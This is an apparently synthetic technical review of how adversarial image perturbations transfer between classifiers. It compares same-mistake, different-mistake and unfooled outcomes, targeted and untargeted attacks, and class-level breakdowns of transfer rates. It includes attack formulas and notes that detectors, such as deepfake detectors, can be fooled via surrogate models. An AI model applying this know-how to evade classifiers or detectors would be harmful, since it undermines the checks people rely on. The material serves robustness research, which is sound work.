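# Label-level analysis of adversarial transfer: do perturbations exploit class features that two models share?

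## Adversarial examples, transfer between models, and the question of which wrong label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and computes a score for each class in a fixed set. The class with the highest score becomes the label. CIFAR-10, a common research dataset, has ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger one, has 1,000. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the correct class scores highest for as many labelled pictures as possible. The runner-up label is the class with the second-highest score on an unaltered picture. It has no role in everyday use of a classifier, but it is important in the analysis below.

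An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration is called the perturbation. Attackers keep it within a size limit, written ε (epsilon), which usually caps the change to any single pixel value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, follows common practice and sets ε at 16/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 16. Other studies cap the overall length of the perturbation instead. Under either limit, a person should still see the original object, so the correct label, called the true class, does not change.

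### How an attack moves the scores

The simplest attack needs one calculation. A loss function J measures how badly the model does on a picture x whose true class is y, and the gradient of J with respect to x gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel value by the full allowance in that direction:

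x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the adversarial example, θ stands for the weights, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Such a small change works because it is spread across many pixel values. If a score were a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, the best such step would shift it by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, with ε at 0.03 and m at 0.01 (invented figures), each value would shift the score by 0.0003 on average, and all of them together by about 0.92. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though more complicated, behave enough like weighted sums for the step to work. With ε at 0.1, it raised one network's error rate on CIFAR-10 to 87%.

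The step changes all the class scores at once. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the gradient pushes the true class down and pushes each wrong class up in proportion to the probability the model already gives that class. An attack that doesn't specify a wrong label therefore still tends to favor the most probable one.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success. It searches within the size limit for the picture with the highest loss on the true class. A targeted attack fixes an intended label, such as "dog", and searches for the picture with the lowest loss on that label. Stronger versions of both repeat the gradient step and bring the result back within the limit each time. Wang and colleagues use 10 repetitions for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

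### Transfer and its three outcomes

Computing the gradient requires full access to the model, which an attacker often lacks. The attacker can instead compute the example on a different model, called the surrogate or source model, and then try it on the model they want to fool, called the target model. If the example also fools the target model, it has transferred. A target model can face both targeted and untargeted attacks, despite the similar names.

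In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all labelled correctly and attacked each network in turn. After untargeted attacks, the other four networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the perturbed pictures. Random noise of about the same strength left every network at least 66% accurate, so damage to the picture alone does not explain the errors. After targeted attacks on a single network, however, the other networks gave the intended label at most 4% of the time.

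An invented picture shows what lies between those two results. A photograph shows a cat, and both models label it correctly. An attacker perturbs it until the surrogate's label is "dog". The target model can now do three things:

| Target model's label | Outcome | Success for an untargeted attack? | Success for a targeted attack with intended label "dog"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Unfooled | No | No |
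| Frog | Different mistake | Yes | No |
| Dog | Same mistake | Yes | Yes |

The three-way split and the cat, dog and frog example come from *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021), which measures each outcome as a ratio. The standard success rate for untargeted attacks is the fraction of adversarial examples on which the target model's label differs from the true class, so "frog" and "dog" count alike. If 600 of 1,000 perturbed pictures fool the target model, the rate is 60% whether the two models share the wrong label in 550 of those cases or in 50. A targeted success rate instead groups "frog" with "cat", counting both as failures.

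Early measurements suggested that two models fooled by the same adversarial example often give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on two simpler models. When both the deep network and the simpler model erred, a linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on distance from learned reference points, did so 54.3% of the time. Those tests had ten classes. Even on ImageNet, where each image has 999 possible wrong labels, Liu and colleagues found 12% to 40% agreement between pairs of different networks. They called this the same mistake effect.

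### What counts as a feature

One popular account of these matches relies on the idea of a feature, which needs a definition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, rescaled so that over the whole dataset it has mean zero and variance one. It is useful, to degree ρ, if it correlates with the true label:

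E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ greater than zero

E denotes the average over the data. For example, if a hypothetical feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of pictures, then y·f(x) is +1 for those pictures and −1 for the other 20%, so the average is 0.6.

A useful feature is robust if its correlation with the label stays positive after an adversary has picked the worst allowed perturbation for every picture. If the adversary can reverse the invented feature on only a tenth of pictures, the average drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and the feature is robust. If the adversary can reverse it on every picture, the average becomes −1 and the feature is non-robust. It still predicts the label on ordinary data, but a small perturbation turns it into evidence for the wrong class. Standard training does not discourage non-robust features, because the loss rewards whatever predicts the label, and a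 faint texture no person would notice can predict it as well as ears or a tail.

Ilyas and colleagues remark that the framework extends easily to more classes, but the extension raises a new issue about which wrong label a model gives. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, but with ten, a pattern can be evidence against "cat" without being evidence for "dog" in particular. A class-specific feature is a pattern that raises a model's score for one particular class. Whether a feature is useful or robust depends on the data and the size limit, whereas whether it is class-specific depends on the model. One network may have learned to associate a certain texture with dogs, while another associates it with frogs or does not use it.

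### Four explanations for a matching label

If the target model also outputs "dog", the match has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same set of results.

One explanation is that the models share class features, so the perturbation contains patterns that both learned as signs of a dog. Ilyas and colleagues reason that models trained on samples from the same data will tend to pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that adds these features for one model also adds them for the other. Five years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a similar idea, that networks trained on one task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, with roughly the same weights. If the explanation is right, the two models' wrong labels should still match when the attacker picks the intended label at random, even when that class looks nothing like the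 true one. The perturbed pictures, labeled as dogs, should also teach a new model something about real dogs, which the relabel-and-train test checks.

Two models that share features can still give a perturbed cat different wrong labels, such as "dog" and "frog". Waseda and colleagues suggest that the image can carry features of both classes, with one model giving more weight to the dog features and the other to the frog features. This is plausible, but it makes the shared-feature theory harder to refute, because the theory is then equally consistent with the same mistake and with different mistakes. Counting these outcomes cannot test the theory without separate evidence about which features the perturbation contains. Ilyas and colleagues also allow that adversarial examples may arise from causes other than non-robust features.

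A simpler possibility is that the perturbation only removes the features that identify the cat. Each model then gives its own second-ranked label, and the two labels match because both models have learned, correctly, that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. The best figures for this come from *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021). Among adversarial examples that transferred between seven networks, 71% received a label from the top five for the clean picture, and 59.6% received one from the top three. Since the true class ranks first, the top five contain only four of the 999 wrong labels. About 84% of the examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives received the label of another canine.

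These numbers fit erasure well but don't prove it. A perturbation that added dog features to a picture of a cat would also tend to produce the runner-up label, because the runner-up, "dog", needs the smallest increase in score to overtake "cat". One of the two attacks also had a size limit of 38/255, more than twice the customary one, which leaves more room for simple damage to the picture. Three predictions could separate erasure from shared features. If erasure is the whole explanation, the two models' rankings on clean pictures should be enough to predict their wrong labels, matches should largely disappear where the runners-up differ, and the target model should not be especially likely to choose an intended label that was drawn at random.

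Two models may also agree on a wrong label because both favour a few labels whatever the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed single perturbations that fool a network on most pictures. When they added one to ImageNet photographs and recorded how GoogLeNet relabelled each class, most classes went to a handful of "dominant labels". They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a similar imbalance when they fed pure random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Of its confident answers, 49.7% were "frog", and none were "airplane" or "truck". If two models each put half their errors on "frog" independently, they would agree on "frog" in a quarter of cases. Under this explanation, the same few wrong labels should turn up for every true class, and the surplus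 of matches should disappear once the analyst allows for how often each model uses each label.

Chance is the remaining explanation for two models agreeing on a wrong label. If wrong labels were spread evenly and independently, two models that both erred would agree one time in nine with ten classes, about 1% of the time with 100 classes, and 0.1% with 1,000. Few real results are this low, but agreement above these rates is only weak evidence of shared class features, because runner-up classes and favoured labels also produce it.

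### Why the answer matters

People often use a second model to catch the first one's errors. If one model answers "dog" and the other "frog", the disagreement is a warning, but if both wrongly answer "dog", comparing their labels won't reveal the mistake and a majority vote will confirm it. Models can make the same error without any attacker. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third for random choice. More accurate models agreed more. However, the size of the excess agreement depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of data with question difficulty included in the baseline, and much of the excess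 shrank or changed sign.

The cause of a match affects what a defender can do about it. If two models share class features because they learned from similar data, swapping one architecture for another may give little protection. Some defences could increase transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that models hardened by training on adversarial examples make better surrogates, and suggests that such training pushes different models towards the same features.

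The cause also determines how to read a published transfer rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that a high untargeted rate at the usual limit of 16/255 may reflect general distortion, which lowers accuracy on many models even if they share no weakness. They prefer a limit of 4/255, with targeted attacks at 16/255 as a further check. Targeted attacks at the smaller limit hardly ever transferred in their tests, so a near-zero rate there is weak evidence for or against a shared weakness. Low rates can also mislead. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between programs that detect faked images depended heavily on how the surrogate and target were related, so a detector that resists examples from one surrogate may still be fooled by examples from another.

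## Choosing the images and the attack, and sorting each result

Counting matching labels helps to choose between these explanations only if the perturbation caused every mistake counted. Models also mislabel some unperturbed images, and an attack can fail even on its own surrogate, so Waseda and colleagues filter the images before counting.

### The procedure

The analyst keeps only the images that both models label correctly, perturbs each one to fool the surrogate, and discards the attempts that leave the surrogate's label unchanged. The target model then labels the remaining perturbed images, and the analyst sorts each result into one of the three groups: unfooled, different mistake or same mistake.

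In symbols, let F₁ be the surrogate, F₂ the target model, x the clean picture, y its true class, x′ the adversarial example and y₁ the surrogate's wrong label. An example enters the count only if

F₁(x) = y, F₂(x) = y and F₁(x′) = y₁, with y₁ ≠ y

With P as the fraction of these examples, the three measures are:

- Unfooled ratio = P[F₂(x′) = y]
- Different-mistake ratio = P[F₂(x′) = y₂], where y₂ is neither y nor y₁
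- Same-mistake ratio = P[F₂(x′) = y₁]

They add up to 1. The last two together make the fooled rate, the fraction of examples that the target model gets wrong in any way. Dividing the same-mistake ratio by the fooled rate gives the same-mistake share, which is the fraction of joint errors where the wrong labels match. So

same-mistake ratio = fooled rate × same-mistake share

The condition F₁(x) = y removes pictures that the surrogate already mislabels. An attack on one of those would count as a success even if the perturbation did nothing, and y₁ would then be an ordinary error. The condition F₂(x) = y does the same for the target model. Without it, a target that mislabels 10% of clean pictures would have a fooled rate of 10% even if the perturbation had no effect on it. Some of those errors would also match the surrogate's, because models trained on similar data share some of their ordinary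 mistakes. The last condition removes failed attacks, which leave no wrong surrogate label to compare with the target's.

Waseda and colleagues used 2,000 test images that every model in their main experiments labelled correctly, so that all pairs of models were tested on the same images. But the more models a study includes, the fewer difficult images pass this filter, so its results describe images that were easy to begin with.

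Rounding pixel values and the choice of model weights can also change a label. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test adversarial examples as unrounded numbers, although a real attacker would usually submit an image file. They recommend saving the image first. Saving rounds the pixel values, which may return a borderline example to its true class, so both models should label the same saved file. They also note that the torchvision library now offers ResNet weights that are more robust than the old ones. "ResNet-50" can therefore mean two different models, and a study needs to specify which weights it used.

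### Which examples belong in the denominator

Papers use "transfer rate" for several fractions. *Season* (2026) starts from 5,000 ImageNet pictures that the surrogate labels correctly, but does not require its eight target models to label them correctly too. *STROKE* (2026) counts any change in the target model's label as a success, even a change from a wrong label to the right one. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) uses a stricter definition. It requires the two models to agree both before and after the perturbation, so a different mistake by the target does not count as transfer.

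*StyleAT* (2026), a study of face recognition, divides the success rate on the target model by the success rate on the surrogate and treats a result of 1 as perfect transfer. But the ratio would also be 1 if each model failed on half the pictures and no picture fooled both. It can exceed 1 as well. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the one-step attack fooled its surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 49.2% of 1,000 pictures and another network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. At least 54 of VGG-16's errors must therefore have come from examples that did not fool the surrogate. The benchmark still counts these as transfers because its success rate covers every adversarial example, whether or not it fooled the surrogate.

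*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) defines transfer as a conditional probability, with the same three conditions as Waseda and colleagues. The alternative is a joint probability, the fraction of all pictures that both models label correctly and for which the adversarial example fools both the surrogate and the target model. Suppose two models label the same 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly. One attack fools the surrogate on 600 of them and a weaker one on 400, and half of each attack's successes also fool the target model. The joint rates are 30% and 20%, while the conditional rate is 50% for both. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny prefers the conditional version because the joint one also depends on the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate.

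That argument is sound, but conditioning doesn't make two attacks fully comparable, because the two conditional rates can come from different sets of pictures. The 400 pictures on which the weaker attack worked may be the easier ones to disturb, for the target model as well as for the surrogate.

Targeted attacks require a further choice of measure. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses four, all on pictures that both models label correctly. "Error" is the fraction of adversarial examples that the target model gets wrong, and "targeted success rate" is the fraction to which it gives the intended label. Neither depends on what the surrogate did. The "untargeted transfer rate" covers only examples that fooled the surrogate, so it is the same as the fooled rate. The "targeted transfer rate" is the fraction of examples given the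 intended label by the surrogate that also receive it from the target model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's targeted definition is the same.

Waseda and colleagues, by contrast, count the surrogate as fooled by any wrong label, even in a targeted attack, and compare the target model with the label the surrogate actually gave. The measures can then disagree about a single picture. Take a cat with "dog" as the intended label:

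| Surrogate's label | Target model's label | Three-outcome sorting | Targeted transfer rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | Same mistake | Success | Success |
| Dog | Frog | Different mistake | Failure | Failure |
| Deer | Deer | Same mistake | Left out | Failure |
| Deer | Dog | Different mistake | Left out | Success |
| Cat | Dog | Left out | Left out | Success |

The third and fourth rows matter most for label-level analysis. In the third, the models agree on a label that nobody chose. In the fourth, the target model gives the intended label although the surrogate does not. This might be a sign of dog features that the surrogate weighs less heavily, or it might be an accident. An analyst who stores the true class, the intended label and both models' answers for each picture can compute all of these measures later. Each model's runner-up label on the clean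 picture is also worth storing, because it can be used to test the erasure explanation.

Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison of a deep network with two simpler models shows how much the denominator can change a conclusion. The deep network was a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The linear classifier (softmax regression) gave the same wrong label to 54.6% of all the examples that fooled the maxout network, and the radial basis function (RBF) network did so for only 16.0%. When only joint errors are counted, these figures rise to the 84.6% and 54.3% quoted earlier.

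Dividing the first pair of figures, the same-mistake ratios, by the second pair, the same-mistake shares, gives fooled rates of about 65% for the linear classifier and 29% for the RBF network. The linear classifier's same-mistake ratio is 3.4 times the RBF network's because it is fooled 2.2 times as often and, once fooled, agrees with the maxout network 1.6 times as often. The RBF network resists most of the examples but agrees with the maxout network on over half of those that fool it, so the 16.0% alone could make the two networks seem to have little in common. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the different error rates. They also found that the RBF network gave the linear classifier's label 53.6% of the time, about as often as it gave the maxout network's, so the match does not depend on one of the two models being the surrogate.

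Waseda and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between the fooled rate and the same-mistake ratio, and infer that the tendency to cause same mistakes is closely tied to the ability to fool the target model at all. But the same-mistake ratio is the fooled rate multiplied by the same-mistake share, so the two would rise together even if the share stayed constant. The share is therefore a better measure of whether similar models agree more.

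### Labels that emerge and labels that the analyst imposes

An untargeted attack often pushes the surrogate toward a class that both models ranked second before the attack, so both shared features and simple erasure would produce a high same-mistake share. In a targeted attack, the analyst can choose the label without looking at the image, so confusion between similar classes is a much weaker explanation for a match.

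Waseda and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted attacks on a dataset of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. Untargeted attacks produced same mistakes at a high rate. When the attacks aimed at randomly chosen labels, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target model, the same-mistake share was only 9.4%, 6.0% and 9.8% for three different attacks. Labels spread evenly at random would match about 1% of the time, so chance doesn't explain all of the agreement. Waseda and colleagues interpret the high untargeted rate as a sign of class-specific non-robust features. But many of these aircraft look almost alike, so the rate is at least as good a sign that the two models share runner-up classes. The lower targeted figures are better evidence for their claim.

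A targeted attack can fail to produce its intended label even on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues found that one-step targeted attacks on ImageNet models mostly failed this way, however large the perturbation. They moved one image along the gradient direction and a random direction perpendicular to it, and across that whole plane each model gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. An attack that can only move along one line is therefore unlikely to reach a label chosen in advance. Waseda and colleagues include a one-step targeted attack in their tests, and some of its same mistakes may be on labels other than the intended one. A study of targeted transfer should therefore report how often the surrogate itself gave the intended label.

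Waseda and colleagues also tried two attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate. These perturbations hardly transferred, even to an earlier training stage of the same network, so too few images fooled both models for any analysis of labels.

The overall error rate and the rate of intended labels can also rank attacks in opposite orders. Inkawhich and colleagues drew a random intended label for each ImageNet picture and tested several attacks with the network DenseNet-121 as surrogate and VGG-19 as target model:

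| Attack | Target model wrong | Target model gives intended label | Intended label as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard momentum attack | 48.6% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New attack that also suppresses the true class | 91.9% | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| New attack that also moves the picture's internal features away from the original | 81.2% | 29.0% | 35.7% |

Under the standard attack, 97% of the target model's errors were labels other than the intended one. Counting only errors would have made that attack look moderately transferable. The second attack caused more errors than the third but produced the intended label less often. The second attack has an extra term that suppresses features of the true class, so the result is consistent with removing one class and adding another being separate effects, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

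### How often intended labels transfer

For some years, the standard view was that targeted transfer nearly always fails. Liu and colleagues reported in 2016 that only 0% to 4% of intended labels carried over from a single surrogate, and that larger perturbations did not help. Even when they counted every case where the intended label was among the target model's top five classes, the best rate was 10%.

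They did much better with an ensemble, in which the attack lowers the loss on several models at once. They targeted each of their five networks in turn, using the other four as surrogates. The held-out network gave the intended label for 38%, 43% and 46% of the pictures when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16, and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. Each held-out ResNet had the other two ResNets among its surrogates, which probably explains part of the difference. The ensemble perturbations were also larger than those from single surrogates, with a typical change per pixel value of about 30 rather than 23 on the 0 to 255 scale. With 100 pictures, GoogLeNet's 11% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 19%.

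Success rates from a single surrogate have since risen a lot, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark attacks a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, each with a fixed intended label. The best method reached 93.6% on one undefended target model, Visformer, and 41.5% on another, ViT. A weaker method produced the intended label every time on the surrogate but only 0.9% of the time on ViT. A model defended by training on adversarial examples gave the intended label at most 0.3% of the time for every method except one called OPS. The benchmark lists OPS at 45.2% on that model, with similarly high figures for three other defences where most methods score near zero. These OPS figures look more like the benchmark's untargeted results and need checking before use.

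These rates are unconditional, so a low rate can mean that the attack failed on the surrogate. With one method in the benchmark, the surrogate, ResNet-50, predicted the attack's chosen label for only 34.3% of the images, and VGG-16 did so for 19.4%. With another method, the rates were 100% and 6.2%. Up to 57% of the first method's successes on the surrogate may therefore have transferred to VGG-16, compared with 6.2% of the second's.

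The choice of intended labels affects the figures at least as much. In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues tested methods that train a separate network, a generator, to produce perturbations for given classes, and averaged the results over eight fixed intended classes. Their own generator reached 33% to 78% on other undefended models from one surrogate and 40% to 88% from a second. Two earlier generators, C-GSP and CGNC, reached 21% to 86% across both surrogates. An older method without a generator reached 0.6% to 6.5% from the first surrogate.

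*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) tested the same two generators on 800 ImageNet classes absent from their training. With VGG-19 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their success rates on other models fell to about 2% or less. Neither generator could impose an unseen class on its own surrogate more than 3.7% of the time, so the low rates don't show a failure of transfer. The paper's own method, which takes an example image of the intended class instead of a class name, reached 4% to 41% on the same classes with VGG-19 as the surrogate. An average over eight classes seen in training is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would perform when the intended label is drawn from all 1,000.

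### Random, distant and similar intended labels

Attack success also varies with the target class. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that a ResNet target model gave the intended label 95.3% of the time when it was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". The paper attributes this to models recognising some classes by robust features, such as colour, that are hard to imitate with a small perturbation. Two studies of the same attack and models could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one targeted "bicycle" and the other "road".

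Drawing the intended label at random for each picture deals with this by averaging, but it adds noise. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) found that random labels made its transfer results fluctuate widely, because turning a cat into a dog is easier than turning it into an airplane. Larger samples reduce this noise. Inkawhich and colleagues averaged over four random sets of 10,000 pictures, and the standard deviation of every rate stayed below one percentage point. Researchers comparing two attacks can also give each picture the same random label under both.

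Drawing the intended labels at random still produces some easy pairs. With ten classes, about one cat picture in nine will get "dog" as its intended label. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the intended class is among the target model's top five predictions. It also reports a second success rate that excludes pictures whose clean version already had the intended class in the top five. An analyst who counts only the top label could similarly exclude pictures whose intended label was already ranked second by either model.

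Choosing a target label far in meaning from the true class makes a match harder to attribute to ordinary confusion. Liu and colleagues chose such labels by hand, for example "sea lion" for a pug. But a hand-picked list is difficult for others to reproduce, and classes with distant meanings can still look similar. Distant labels also transfer less often, which leaves fewer matches to study.

Similar labels, by contrast, give plenty of matches, but a model that can no longer recognize a cat would predict "dog" anyway. Comparing them with random labels still gives a rough idea of how much class resemblance contributes. Each result also needs to include the direction of the label change. In a test on handwritten digits, *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) found that an attack turned 9 into 7 in 94.4% of cases but 7 into 9 in only 20.8%. Those rates are for the attacked model, before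 any transfer.

### A worked example

Waseda and colleagues report full counts for one comparison, enough to try out the measures. They took 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, gave each a random intended label, and ran a ten-step targeted attack on ResNet-18. They repeated the attack on an ensemble of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, with the same intended labels and the same limit on perturbation size. ResNet-18 counts as the surrogate in both cases, and VGG-16 is the target model. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

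| | Single surrogate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| Target model unfooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake | 426 | 842 |
| **Examples that fooled the surrogate** | **4,586** | **3,012** |
| Fooled rate | 14.7% | 35.1% |
| Same-mistake ratio | 9.3% | 28.0% |
| Different-mistake ratio | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Same-mistake share | 63.0% | 79.6% |

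For the single surrogate, the attack failed on 414 pictures, leaving 4,586. VGG-16 misclassified 676 of these (250 + 426), a fooled rate of 14.7%. It gave the same label as the surrogate on 426 of the 676, or 63.0%. Both shares in the table are far above the one in nine expected if wrong labels were spread evenly and independently.

Waseda and colleagues expected different mistakes to decrease under the ensemble attack, because a perturbation that must work on two networks should rely on features that many models use. They report this decrease, and the count did fall from 250 to 216, but far fewer examples fooled the surrogate under the ensemble attack. Among the examples that fooled it, the share that led to different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. This rise is about three times its standard error if one treats the two groups as independent samples, so it is probably not noise. The ensemble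 attack made VGG-16 err more often in both ways, but the rate of same mistakes grew much faster, so the share of different mistakes among joint errors fell from 37.0% to 20.4%.

That pattern still favours their account over one in which the ensemble just damages the picture more, since general damage would not obviously make the labels match better. The size of the effect is less certain. The fooled rate rose 2.4-fold, but joint errors rose only 1.6-fold, from 13.5% to 21.2% of all 5,000 pictures. Selection may explain part of the 2.4-fold rise, because the 3,012 pictures on which the ensemble attack fooled ResNet-18 could be the easiest to push across a class boundary in any network. Both attacks must have fooled ResNet-18 on at least 2,598 of the same pictures, and comparing VGG-16's answers on those alone would show how much of the change is due to the perturbation.

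## Breaking transfer down by class

In Waseda and colleagues' single-surrogate attack on CIFAR-10, the same-mistake share was 63.0%, but that figure pools ten true classes and every wrong label. The two models might agree about equally often for every class, which would suggest that they have a lot in common. Or they might agree on nearly every cat, which both call "dog", and on little else, in which case the agreement might only reflect how much cats look like dogs.

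An analyst can group the results in three ways. Grouping by true class shows which inputs are easy to perturb into a wrong label. Grouping by wrong label shows which classes the models most often predict by mistake. The label table counts each pair of wrong labels, one from the surrogate and one from the target model, so unlike the other two groupings it shows which wrong labels occur together.

Results split by true class should include both the fooled rate and the same-mistake share, because either can be high when the other is low. A target model might misclassify 80% of perturbed cats but spread them over many labels. The same model might misclassify only 10% of perturbed trucks but label nearly all of that 10% "car", as the surrogate does.

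### Reading a label table

This invented table covers 300 joint errors, 60 for each label the surrogate gave. Rows are the surrogate's wrong labels and columns are the target model's.

| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Car | Truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 30 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| **Dog** | 12 | 32 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| **Frog** | 3 | 3 | 52 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| **Car** | 1 | 1 | 14 | 30 | 14 | 60 |
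| **Truck** | 1 | 1 | 14 | 12 | 32 | 60 |
| **Total** | 47 | 51 | 108 | 45 | 49 | 300 |

The diagonal counts the 176 cases where both models make the same mistake, a same-mistake share of 59%. In the other 124 cases, the models make different mistakes, and these are spread unevenly.

Of those 124, 52 fall in two blocks, one where the two labels are "cat" and "dog" and one where they are "car" and "truck". Merging each pair into a single group would raise agreement from 59% to 76%, so the models often agree on the general category but not the exact class. Such blocks are easy to see only if the rows and columns are ordered so that similar classes sit next to each other.

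Another 56 different mistakes are in the "frog" column. The target model gives "frog" 108 times, but the surrogate gives it only 60 times. For each of the surrogate's other labels, the target model gives "frog" in 14 of 60 cases, so perhaps 14 of the 52 matches on "frog" would have occurred whatever the surrogate's label. Because of this imbalance, the agreement rate also depends on which model's "frog" labels are counted. The target model agrees with 87% of the surrogate's "frog" labels (52 of 60), while the surrogate agrees with only 48% of the target model's (52 of 108).

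The table leaves out the true class, which alone can produce a strong diagonal. If both models mislabel most perturbed cats as "dog" and most perturbed cars as "truck", they will often agree even if their answers for any particular cat are unrelated. A separate table for each true class removes this effect but needs far more data. With ten classes there are 810 combinations of a true class and two wrong labels, and with 100 classes there are 980,100.

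### Averaging over images and over classes

Suppose a study finds 400 joint errors on dogs, with a same-mistake share of 80%, and 25 on each of four other classes, each with a share of 40%. Pooling all 500 errors gives a share of 72%, while averaging the five classes' shares gives 48%. Both figures are correct, but the pooled figure weights every joint error equally, so it mostly reflects the dog class. The class average gives a class with 25 errors as much weight as one with 400.

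Real data can be just as uneven across classes. Ozbulak and colleagues started from the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class, and kept the 19,025 images that all seven of their networks labelled correctly. About 66% of the bird images passed this filter, but only 20% of the beverage images did. From the images they kept, they made 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred, about 15 per image overall, but 12 for birds, 21 for dogs and 31 for beverages. Dogs and their relatives are 13% of the images and 18% of the examples, so an average over examples gives them more weight than an average over images would.

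A headline success rate may also come from a single class. The main ImageNet comparison in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses "hen" as the intended label and reports an average success rate of 69.7% over seven families of target models. "Hen" had the highest rate of the five intended labels the paper tried. Sombreros, jeans and amphibious vehicles reached 64% to 69%, but "labrador retriever" reached only 23.0%. The average over all five labels is 58.6%.

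The low figure for labradors might be due to competition from other dog breeds. "Labrador retriever" was among the target model's top five labels 63.4% of the time, so it often ranked high without being first. A count of the labels that ranked above it would show whether other breeds were the cause.

Averaging over target models can hide as much as averaging over classes, because how hard a label is to impose can depend on the model. On CIFAR-100, the same paper's attack produced the intended label "road" on 15% to 27% of pictures for five families of convolutional networks, but on 93% and 87% for two families of transformer networks. The transformers were also much more accurate on clean pictures, so the gap may not be due to architecture.

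### Errors that stay among similar classes

In Ozbulak and colleagues' study, the target model gave 71.1% of the transferred examples a label that it had ranked in its top five for the clean picture. (The text also gives a count of 215,717 examples, which would be 74.6%, but the separate results for the two attacks combine to 71.1%.) The researchers also grouped the classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and counted how often the wrong label was in the same group as the true class. The rate was 84.6% for dogs and their relatives but only 44.3% for hoofed mammals.

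The dog figure looks much more impressive, but the dog group has 130 classes and the hoofed mammals have 17. If a wrong label were drawn evenly from the 999 available, it would land in the dog group 129 times in 999, or 12.9% of the time, and among the hoofed mammals 1.6% of the time. The table applies the same correction to four other groups:

| Group of the true class | Classes | Wrong label in same group | Uniform chance | Ratio | Wrong label in original top five |
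|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 14 | 80.0% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% | 28 | 71.6% |
| Cats and relatives | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 | 75.9% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 63.8% |

Hoofed mammals stay in their group 28 times as often as expected by chance, compared with 6.6 times for dogs. In percentage points, however, dogs are further above chance, by 72 points against 43, so a study should say which scale it uses. Uniform chance is also a crude baseline, because models don't spread their errors evenly.

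Adversarial images of mechanisms are rarely misclassified as other mechanisms, yet nearly two-thirds of their wrong labels were among the top five predictions for the original image. These errors still go to classes that the target model treats as similar. WordNet groups classes by meaning, and two objects with the same function may look nothing alike. An analyst looking for blocks in a label table should therefore also try grouping classes by how often models confuse them on clean images.

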